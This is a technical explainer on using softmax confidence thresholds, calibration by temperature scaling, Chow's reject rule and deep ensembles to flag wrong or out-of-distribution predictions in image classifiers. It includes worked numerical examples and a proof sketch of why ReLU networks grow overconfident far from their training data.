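# Softmax thresholds and deep ensembles as safeguards against unfamiliar inputs, and where they fail

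## What a classifier's confidence does and does not tell

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Developers train a neural network on labelled examples, and the trained network gives each class a probability. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and someone feeds the network a photograph of an airplane. Neither label is right, but the network must still divide a total probability of 1 between them. If the photograph happens to contain features that separated cats from dogs during training, the network may put, say, 95% on cat, although an airplane looks nothing like either animal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this case to argue that training a network only to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what sets both apart from everything else.

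Ordinary training and testing never expose the problem because they assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. Nobody can guarantee that it holds once a system is in use, so engineers often add one of two safeguards. They reject any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold, or they train several networks, average the outputs and treat disagreement as a warning. Both safeguards rely on the same kind of probabilities that were wrong for the airplane.

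### Where the probabilities come from

The last layer of the network gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If the logits are 4 for cat and 1 for dog, their exponentials are 54.60 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 57.32, gives outputs of 0.953 for cat and 0.047 for dog. The larger output, 0.953, is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

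Subtracting 6 from both logits gives −2 and −5. The exponentials shrink to 0.135 and 0.007, but their ratio is the same as before, so cat again gets 0.953. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the confidence measures only how strong the evidence for cat is relative to dog. A picture with strong evidence for cat can therefore get the same confidence as one with hardly any evidence for either animal.

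A classifier's confidence can still be useful. The classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95 in 100 of its predictions at 95% confidence are correct. But calibration is an average over the inputs used to check it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, and she can't learn that from a good average over other patients. An average over pictures of cats and dogs is even less informative about the classifier's reliability on a picture of an airplane.

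### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network's prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains no matter how much data is collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better data could remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might give fifty-fifty odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the second.

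A network trained on handwritten digits can face two kinds of uncertainty. A scanned stroke might be so blurred that about half the people who wrote marks exactly like it meant a 1 and half meant a 7. More scans of the same quality would not remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. Softmax can express it well by assigning about 0.5 to each digit. If the scan instead shows the letter K, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the training data contained no letters and so did not determine what the network should output for one. Asking about aleatoric uncertainty makes little sense here, since there is no frequency with which a K turns out to be a 3.

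In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and ambiguous digits with several plausible labels. They then tested the networks on pictures of clothing. They measured softmax entropy, which is high when the outputs spread evenly over the classes and low when one class dominates. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For the clothing it was arbitrary, and the same picture could get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the same data.

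*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports a more favorable result with clean digits. A small network trained on three classes of MNIST reliably gave low confidence to pictures of clothing. The two findings are probably compatible. When nearly all familiar digits are easy, low confidence is a fair sign that an input is unfamiliar. When the familiar data also includes ambiguous digits, a low-confidence input may be either ambiguous or unfamiliar, and the confidence alone is not enough to determine which. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a probability of one half for heads.

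The border between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the setting. A sharper scan of the blurred stroke, or a recording of how the pen moved, might show plainly that the writer meant a 7. That would remove uncertainty that no number of blurry scans could. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe this remedy as richer data, as opposed to just more data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because how an uncertainty is labelled depends on the chosen model class and features. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) adds that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. The distinction is safe to use as long as the inputs, the classes and the type of model stay fixed.

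### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A familiar, or in-distribution, input comes from the same distribution as the training data, while an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input comes from a different one. The definition depends on a picture's source more than on how it looks. A hairless cat may be rare in the training distribution and still belong to it. Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection because an outlier can be a rare example from the training distribution.

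Distributions can change in two ways that call for opposite responses:

- New-class shift (the literature says semantic shift) brings inputs that belong to none of the trained classes. The airplane is one, and so is the letter K. The network cannot reach a correct label, because its list does not contain one.
- Covariate shift brings inputs that still belong to a trained class but look different: blurred photographs, cartoons in place of photographs, typed digits in place of handwritten ones. A correct label exists and the network may well find it.

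Researchers also divide new-class shift into near and far. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a wolf is near and an airplane is far. These terms describe resemblance as a person would judge it, and the airplane case already suggests that a network's features need not match that judgment.

Neighbouring fields study much the same problem under other names. In open-set recognition, as Salehi and colleagues describe it, a model is trained on some of a dataset's classes and tested on all of them, while novelty detection is the extreme case with only one training class. In anomaly detection, the training set may already contain some abnormal examples.

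### Three tasks that share one number

People use softmax confidence and ensemble disagreement for three purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is to detect wrong answers, whatever their cause. The second is to detect unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the answer is right. The third is to get the network to answer correctly despite a shift, and flagging the input is a poor substitute for that. The table shows what the cat-dog classifier should do for each purpose.

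| Input and output | Spotting a wrong answer | Spotting an unfamiliar input | Answering correctly despite a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "dog" | Reject | Accept | Does not apply |
| Cartoon of a cat, labelled "cat" | Accept | Flag | Success |
| Cartoon of a cat, labelled "dog" | Reject | Flag | Failure |
| Airplane, labelled "cat" | Reject | Flag | No correct answer exists |

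The case in the top row is not rare. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test images from ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, that the network EfficientNet misclassified. It gave 83% to "typewriter keyboard" for one and 88% to "stone wall" for the other. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged either image, because both were familiar.

The tasks conflict in the second row. Designers build image networks so that small changes in appearance don't affect the output, and Li and colleagues observe that this works directly against using the output to detect those changes. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to give more even probabilities on a collection of unfamiliar pictures. It improved detection on most of their new-class benchmarks but lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. A team that wants the cartoon cat labelled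 "cat" and the airplane flagged needs to test for each separately.

Some detection methods avoid this drawback by leaving the classifier alone. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) addresses detection in an already trained network and keeps its predictions on familiar images unchanged. The detector only classifies whether an image comes from a familiar source.

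### How a detector works and how to grade it

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score gives each input a number, such as 1 minus the softmax confidence, where a higher number is a stronger warning. The detector rejects inputs that score above the threshold and accepts the rest. The score and the threshold are chosen separately, and the two common metrics reflect this.

Suppose a tester has 20 familiar pictures and 5 unfamiliar ones, with these confidences (the numbers are invented):

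- Familiar: fourteen pictures at 0.99, three at 0.95, two at 0.80 and one at 0.55.
- Unfamiliar: 0.97, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one. The 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar pictures form 100 pairs. The unfamiliar picture at 0.97 has lower confidence, and so a higher warning score, than 14 of the familiar ones. The pictures at 0.90 and 0.85 each have a higher warning score than 17, the one at 0.70 than 19, and the one at 0.50 than all 20. The total is 87 out of 100, which gives an AUROC of 0.87 without using a threshold. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

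FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. (FPR stands for false positive rate, and "positive" here means familiar.) Accepting 95% of the 20 familiar pictures means accepting 19, which puts the threshold at a confidence of 0.80. Three of the five unfamiliar pictures reach that threshold, so FPR@95 is 60%. The same detector has an AUROC of 0.87 on the same data, which looks good even though the detector accepts most of the unfamiliar pictures at this threshold. The two results are compatible because AUROC counts every correctly ordered pair of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, including the many pairs that involve a very easy cat, while FPR@95 measures errors at a single threshold.

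Measured detection performance also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picked. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored inputs by softmax entropy. The AUROC was 0.944 against photographs of house numbers but 0.894 against CIFAR-100, which holds similar small photographs of other classes.

Softmax confidence carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. Pearce and colleagues reason that a score with no access to epistemic uncertainty should get an AUROC of 0.5, or chance, on this task, yet the softmax results they collected in 2021 ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. Methods built specifically to capture uncertainty typically added 0.01 to 0.05. But an AUROC reveals little about which unfamiliar inputs would get through, such as the airplane classified with 95% confidence.

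### What "reducing epistemic uncertainty" can mean

"Reducing epistemic uncertainty" can refer to three different effects, only one of which adds knowledge the model lacks. Engineers often use the phrase to describe what thresholds and ensembles do.

A confidence threshold withholds answers whose confidence falls below it. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 inputs, and a threshold rejects 150 inputs that include 70 of the mistakes. Coverage, the share of inputs that still get an answer, drops to 85%, and the error rate among those answers drops from 10% to about 3.5%. This can be well worth doing, especially if a person takes over the rejected cases. But the threshold doesn't change the network's weights or outputs, and the classifier still gives the other 30 wrong answers with confidence above the threshold.

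The networks in a deep ensemble train on the same data and differ only in random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Those choices cause part of each network's error, and averaging the networks' outputs cancels some of it. How much it can cancel depends on what else contributes to the error. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) lists five sources of epistemic uncertainty: a type of model that cannot represent the truth, a systematic bias from regularisation and limited data, chance in which training sample was drawn, the randomness of training, and a shift between training and use. By its analysis, the disagreement in a deep ensemble captures only the randomness of training.

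A little algebra shows what this implies for the average. Take the probability of "cat" for one input and measure the expected squared distance between the ensemble's value and the true probability. For M members trained on a shared dataset, it comes to

error = bias² + V_data + V_training / M

where V_data is the variance due to the training sample and V_training the variance due to random training choices. With invented values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.03, a single network has an error of 0.08 and five members bring it to 0.056. No number of members brings it below 0.05. For the airplane the formula does not even apply, because there is no true probability of "cat" to approach.

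Studies disagree about how large the removable part is in practice. Jain and Bates compared the variation between random seeds with the variation between resampled versions of the training data across several deep learning classification tasks. The seeds accounted for most of the variation, which suggests that ensembles can remove the larger share. Jiménez and colleagues were less optimistic after studying a small synthetic regression problem, for which they could generate new datasets. They trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 datasets, and found that a ten-member ensemble underestimated the variance among them. They add that resampling one dataset cannot go beyond what that dataset contains. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jain and Bates divide up the variance under a theory that assumes the model can represent the truth, and their division has no term for an error that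 every member shares or for a change in the source of the inputs. An ensemble can therefore remove most of the variance without addressing either problem.

Removing the ignorance itself requires new, relevant information. Jain and Bates prove that, under their assumptions and for large samples, epistemic uncertainty about a label falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so doubling the data halves the uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues also count a better-specified model or a different learning algorithm as a reduction, which is a reasonable objection to the claim that only data can help. But knowing which model suits the problem still takes information from outside the existing training run. A million more photographs of cats and dogs would help the cat-dog classifier tell the two apart, but they would add no information about airplanes, and the classifier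 would still have only two possible answers.

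## Setting a softmax threshold for rejecting predictions

A softmax threshold needs no retraining and adds only one comparison to each prediction. Setting one up takes six steps:

1. Hold out labelled data that the network did not train on.
2. Compare the network's confidence with its accuracy on that data, and correct the confidence if they differ.
3. Choose a score, which can be softmax confidence or another number computed from the logits.
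4. Choose the threshold, either from the costs of errors and rejections or from the share of inputs the system has to answer.
5. Decide what happens to a rejected input.
6. Check coverage and the error rate again once the system is in use.

Steps 2 to 4 can use the same validation set. Measuring the final error rate requires a separate test set, because the threshold that performs best on one set of examples will usually perform slightly worse on another.

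### When rejecting is cheaper than answering

Long before deep networks existed, engineers asked when a classifier should decline to answer. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which can be corrupted by worn print and noise in the device. He considered how to minimize expected loss and how to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave a general relation between errors and rejections under the best rule.

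That rule is now called Chow's rule. To derive it, suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. Let p be the true probability that the predicted label is correct for a particular input.

- Answering costs 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p.
- Rejecting always costs c.

Rejecting a prediction has a lower expected cost than accepting it when p < 1 − c, where p is the probability of the predicted class and c is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The threshold depends only on this ratio. If an error costs $500 and a human review costs $50, c is 0.1 and the system should reject whenever p is below 0.9. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system should never reject if c is 0.5 or more.

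The costs of errors and rejections can also vary. Missing a tumor is worse than raising a false alarm, and some scans are harder to review than others. The general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* is to abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of rejecting, which covers errors with unequal costs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which each input has its own rejection cost, and so its own threshold.

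The derivation uses the true probability p, but a deployed system only has its softmax confidence. Replacing p with the confidence is safe if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose a network predicts labels for 100 pictures with confidence 0.92 each and gets 20 of them wrong. With c = 0.1, the rule accepts all 100 predictions, for a total loss of 20, while rejecting them all would have given a loss of 10.

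*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold p is on, so the confidence doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. At c = 0.2, a prediction is worth accepting whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Miscalibration does harm when it puts the confidence on the wrong side of the threshold.

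Miscalibration can also differ between classes. A network might be overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs, in which case no single threshold suits both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

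### A worked example

Suppose a team runs its classifier on 1,000 held-out inputs and sorts the results by confidence (the numbers are invented):

| Softmax confidence | Inputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Below 0.7 | 80 | 40 | 50% |

A rejection costs a tenth as much as an error, so c = 0.1. The team compares three options:

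| Threshold | Coverage | Errors among accepted inputs | Error rate | Cost of rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 0 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 40 | 4.3% | 8 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 20 | 36 |

The total loss is lowest at a threshold of 0.9, which is also the threshold that Chow's rule gives. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 rejects another 120 inputs, which adds 12 to the loss, and avoids 24 errors, which subtracts 24. If each rejection added 0.3 to the loss instead of 0.1, the same change would add 36 and still subtract only 24. The three totals would then be 80, 64 and 76, and the best threshold would be 0.7, again equal to 1 − c.

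The 0.9 threshold lowers the error rate, but the classifier had labelled 136 of the 200 rejected inputs correctly, and someone has to deal with all 200. If the available staff can review only 80 inputs per thousand, the system needs a coverage of 92%, so the team has to use a threshold of 0.7 and accept an error rate of 4.3%. Choosing the threshold this way serves Chow's other goal, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

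In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare such results with those of a perfect score, which ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. The classifier in the example is right on 920 of 1,000 inputs, so a perfect score would let it answer those 920 with no errors. With softmax confidence, it makes 40 errors when it answers the same number of inputs.

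The 2% is also only an estimate. With 16 errors in 800 inputs, sampling error alone makes anything from about 1% to 3% plausible. Halving this uncertainty takes four times as many labelled examples, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

If someone gives the classifier a photograph of an airplane, it might output "cat" with a confidence of 0.97. That prediction would be accepted with no threshold and with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. Under Chow's rule, the expected cost of answering is 0.03, compared with 0.1 for rejecting. The actual cost is 1, because both available labels are wrong. The validation set contained no airplanes, so the costs in the table don't include this kind of error. A threshold of 0.98 would reject this photograph, but it would also reject every familiar picture that scores below 0.98, and the next airplane might score 0.99.

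### Checking calibration and correcting it with a temperature

To check calibration, a team sorts its held-out predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A plot of accuracy against confidence is called a reliability diagram, and a well-calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the plot in one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

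ECE = Σ (inputs in bin / all inputs) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In the worked example, the accuracies are 0.98, 0.80 and 0.50. If the average confidences were 0.99, 0.85 and 0.60, the gaps would be 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and the ECE would be 0.022. This ECE looks small even though the confidence in the lowest bin is ten percentage points too high. A team that relies on Chow's rule should therefore check the gaps in the bins near its threshold as well as the ECE.

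Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4% to 10% for most of the image and text classifiers they tested. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 reached 16.5%, with an average confidence far above its accuracy. One possible cause, which they don't claim to have established, is that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. They found the miscalibration easy to correct.

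The correction, called temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

p(class i) = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Setting T = 2 changes the earlier logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog to 2 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence from 0.953 to 0.818. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.

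Developers fit only T, using held-out data, without changing the network's weights. They choose the T that minimizes the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple search finds the minimum. They also point out that if the held-out set is so small that the network makes no mistakes on it, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit makes the network more overconfident. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

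For the network with an ECE of 16.5%, fitting this one number reduced the error to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of weights to the logits. It increased the same network's ECE to 25.5%, probably because so many parameters overfit a small validation set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a trained network.

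### What a temperature can and cannot reorder

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing all of an input's logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. The number of classes determines whether it can change which inputs a system rejects.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

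An input with a larger gap gets a higher confidence at every temperature, so scaling never changes how inputs rank. If a team rejects the least confident 20%, it rejects the same inputs before and after scaling. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) confirmed this for a language model's stated confidence, treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two classes. Scaling did not change the curve of error against coverage.

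With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which one input has a confidence of 0.576 and another 0.512. At T = 3 these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second now ranks higher. Logits of 1, 0 and 0 for the first input and 3, 2.9 and 0 for the second reproduce these numbers. The first input has two moderately weak alternatives, and both gain probability as the temperature rises. The second has one alternative that is already nearly as probable as the top class and one very weak alternative, which gains less than the first input's two alternatives combined.

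Sources disagree about how much this reordering matters. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* predicts that it will affect only a tiny subset of inputs. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A larger comparison found big improvements for some networks, but mostly when T was chosen to improve the ranking instead of the calibration.

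For unfamiliar inputs, the main limitation of temperature scaling is that the temperature comes from familiar data. Suppose a fit on cats and dogs gives T = 2. The airplane's confidence drops from 0.97 to 0.85, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the airplane is rejected. Every cat and dog that scored 0.97 also drops to 0.85 and is rejected. With two classes, this has the same effect as leaving the confidences alone and raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.988. The airplane still ranks above every familiar picture that it ranked above before.

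### Choosing among single-network scores

Softmax confidence uses only the largest probability. Two common alternatives use the network's output differently.

Entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, depends on all the class probabilities. Outputs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same softmax confidence as outputs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 (using natural logarithms). An entropy threshold can therefore accept the first input and reject the second. With two classes, entropy and softmax confidence always rank inputs in the same order.

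The maximum logit is the largest raw score before softmax, so it keeps information about the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. Softmax gives the same confidence for logits of 4 and 1 as for logits of −2 and −5, but the maximum logit is 4 in the first case and −2 in the second. This difference could help identify an unfamiliar input that produces low logits for every class. However, the maximum logit ignores how close the other logits are. Logits of 10 and 9.9 have a high maximum, even though softmax gives the two labels nearly equal probabilities.

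Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compared such scores on 84 trained ImageNet classifiers. They measured how well each score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The results for two of the networks show how much the best choice can vary:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
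| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax confidence, T fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax confidence, T fitted for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Maximum logit after normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |

For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no other score beat plain softmax confidence by a noticeable margin. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, no threshold on plain softmax confidence could reduce the error rate to 2%. Normalizing the logits, by subtracting their mean and dividing by a measure of their overall size, made 2% possible at a coverage of 55.3%. Of all 84 networks, 58 gained considerably from changing the score.

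Cattelan and Silva suspect that softmax confidence performs poorly when a model spreads too much probability over very unlikely classes. A score based mainly on the largest logits avoids this problem. That would also explain why entropy, which counts every class, did even worse than softmax confidence on EfficientNet-V2-XL.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue that the uncertainty score should match the loss a team wants to reduce. If every wrong label is equally bad, softmax confidence is the natural choice. If the team evaluates the predicted probabilities with logarithmic loss, entropy fits better. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, they favor mutual information, which requires more than one set of predictions, so an ordinary single network can't provide it.

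Softmax confidence is a sensible default for rejecting likely mistakes. Testing the alternatives takes little extra computation because they all use the same logits, and tuning the normalized maximum logit required fewer than 500 labelled ImageNet pictures. The decision to switch should depend on the error rate at the coverage the system needs. However, a comparison on familiar pictures can't establish which score is best at detecting unfamiliar ones, such as airplanes.

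### Where softmax confidence became a detection score

Using softmax confidence to detect both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They trained ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech and recorded the softmax confidence for each test input. They compared the confidences of correctly and wrongly classified inputs to see how well mistakes could be detected, then compared confidences on the classifier's usual test set with those on data from another source to do the same for unfamiliar inputs. They measured detection mainly by AUROC.

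| Comparison | AUROC | Average confidence on the errors or unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct against wrong predictions | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes (SUN) | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits against Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits against typed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Newswire text against tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire text against weblogs | 61% | 93% |

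The first two results were good for a method that takes almost no extra computation. The CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified only about 5% of its test images, and those predictions tended to have lower confidence than its correct ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax confidence was a useful baseline for later methods, and they showed that another method could outperform it.

The weblog result was much closer to chance, with an AUROC of 61%. The network in that test had learned to label each word's part of speech from Wall Street Journal articles. Weblogs are closer in style to newspaper articles than tweets are, which made them harder to detect. This is also a covariate shift, since a noun in a weblog is still a noun. High confidence may have been justified for many of the words, so the AUROC is poor for detecting a new source but not necessarily for detecting wrong labels.

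A speech experiment shows the difference between the two purposes more clearly. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise to recordings, which raised a network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Softmax confidence was often a poor way to identify the noisy recordings, with an AUROC of 68% for restaurant noise and 70% for car noise. They then trained an extra component to distinguish clean recordings from artificially distorted ones. It reached 95% and 98% on the same two tests, although its training had not included those kinds of noise. The network's internal features evidently contained information about the noise that its softmax confidence did not.

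### Why a good ranking can come with misleading values

The digit classifier's softmax confidence averaged 91% on random noise, yet it separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and most digits scored even higher than the noise.

In an extreme case, every digit might score 0.999 and every noise image 0.91. The AUROC would be 100%, and a threshold of 0.99 would reject all the noise and keep every digit. But a team that set its threshold by Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would use 0.9 and accept every noise image. The scores rank the images well enough to separate noise from digits, but 0.91 overstates the probability that a noise image's label is right.

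A classifier that is right on 80% of familiar inputs could give every prediction a confidence of 0.8. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which predictions to reject, because every prediction would have the same score. *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020) observes that performance at rejecting predictions depends only on the order of the scores.

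Chow's rule treats the confidence as a probability, so it requires calibrated scores. A team can instead count errors at several thresholds on held-out data, as in the worked example. The totals of 80, 48 and 36 come from counted mistakes, so they would be just as valid if the scores were uncalibrated. When enough labelled data is available, counting is the safer way to choose a threshold, and Chow's rule is a useful check on the result.

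Finding the 0.99 threshold in the noise example requires examples of noise, so neither method can find it from digits alone. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, worked on systems that sort users' requests into known categories. They chose their thresholds on a validation set, which for one dataset included requests from categories left out of training. Such examples let a team choose a threshold for unfamiliar inputs as well as for mistakes, although it may not suit other kinds of unfamiliar inputs.

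### After the threshold is set

The rejection cost c depends on what happens to rejected inputs. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering more medical tests and transferring a caller from an automated system to a person. These alternatives can also make mistakes, which c should include. If a review is 0.04 times as bad as an error and reviewers get 6% of the rejected cases wrong, c is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 and the threshold is 0.90. If they get 20% wrong, c is 0.24 and the threshold should fall to 0.76. A team should measure the reviewers' error rate on rejected inputs, which are probably harder than average.

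The validation results also become less reliable as the inputs change. Cattelan and Silva tested a network that had an accuracy of 80.8% on clean ImageNet pictures and 58.9% on pictures at the second of five levels of corruption. Rejecting the corrupted pictures with low softmax confidence could restore the original accuracy among those accepted, but only 52.3% of the pictures were then accepted. Using a normalized maximum logit instead raised that share to 58.6%. Finding these thresholds required the correct labels for the corrupted pictures, which a team usually doesn't have when the change happens. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar decline in a cancer-detection test. On images from a hospital system that was not in the training data, the accuracy of the accepted predictions fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved.

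Coverage is easy to monitor because it requires no labels, and a sudden drop is a good reason to investigate. But airplanes that score 0.97 are accepted, so they don't lower coverage or reach the people who review rejected inputs. To find them, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted predictions. If someone checks 100 of 10,000 accepted inputs, the chance of seeing any particular airplane is only 1%.

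## Why softmax confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

There are two main accounts of when unfamiliar inputs get confidences as high as the airplane's 0.97. According to a 2018 theorem, multiplying almost any input to a common type of network by a large enough number brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 1. In experiments from 2021, confidence usually fell on unfamiliar pictures, and most of the exceptions had a different cause. The two accounts are compatible because they deal with different kinds of unfamiliar input.

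### Why confidence approaches 1 far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the theorem for ReLU networks. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates between computing weighted sums and applying this function. The proof has four steps:

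1. Each hidden unit is either on, if its weighted sum is positive, or off. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the possible inputs fall into a finite number of regions with one pattern each. Within a region no unit switches, and the whole network reduces to an affine function, which multiplies the input values by fixed numbers and adds fixed offsets. The logit of class k is then v_k · x + a_k, where x is the list of input values, v_k is a list of slopes and a_k is an offset.
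2. Multiplying x by a growing number α moves the input outward along a straight line. Every region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can't come back to it. With finitely many regions, the line eventually runs out of new ones to enter and stays in the last.
3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j). Only the first part depends on α, so the gap changes linearly as the input moves outward.
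4. Let k be the class whose logit rises fastest. Its softmax output is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), with one gap for each other class. All these gaps grow without limit, so the exponentials shrink to zero and the output tends to 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes within a region. If cat and dog had the same slopes, the gap between their logits would stay fixed, and so would the confidence. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, because a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it in every outer region. The result covers "almost any" input because two classes can tie for the fastest-rising logit in a few exact directions. The proof also assumes that input values can grow without limit.

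The proof also covers networks with convolutional layers, skip connections, max and average pooling, and leaky ReLU, because a network built from these parts is still affine on each of finitely many regions.

Training examples influence the slopes mainly in the regions they cover. Beyond the outermost point where a hidden unit switches on or off, the network's slopes stay constant, and no training example penalizes rising confidence there.

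### A case with two classes

Suppose a classifier has two classes and the gap between its logits is 2 times the distance d from some starting point. The confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2d)):

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 |

A fixed offset only delays the rise. If the gap is 2d − 3 at distance d, the network predicts the other class at d = 1, but at d = 5 the confidence is 0.999.

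A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either. In the original example, confidence passes 0.9 at a distance of about 1.1 and 0.999 at about 3.5, so raising the threshold only moves the distance beyond which the system accepts every input. A temperature of 10 has a similar effect, because confidence then reaches 0.99995 at a distance of 50 instead of 5. The scores also rank inputs in the wrong order, because confidence rises with distance until a distant input scores higher than every training example.

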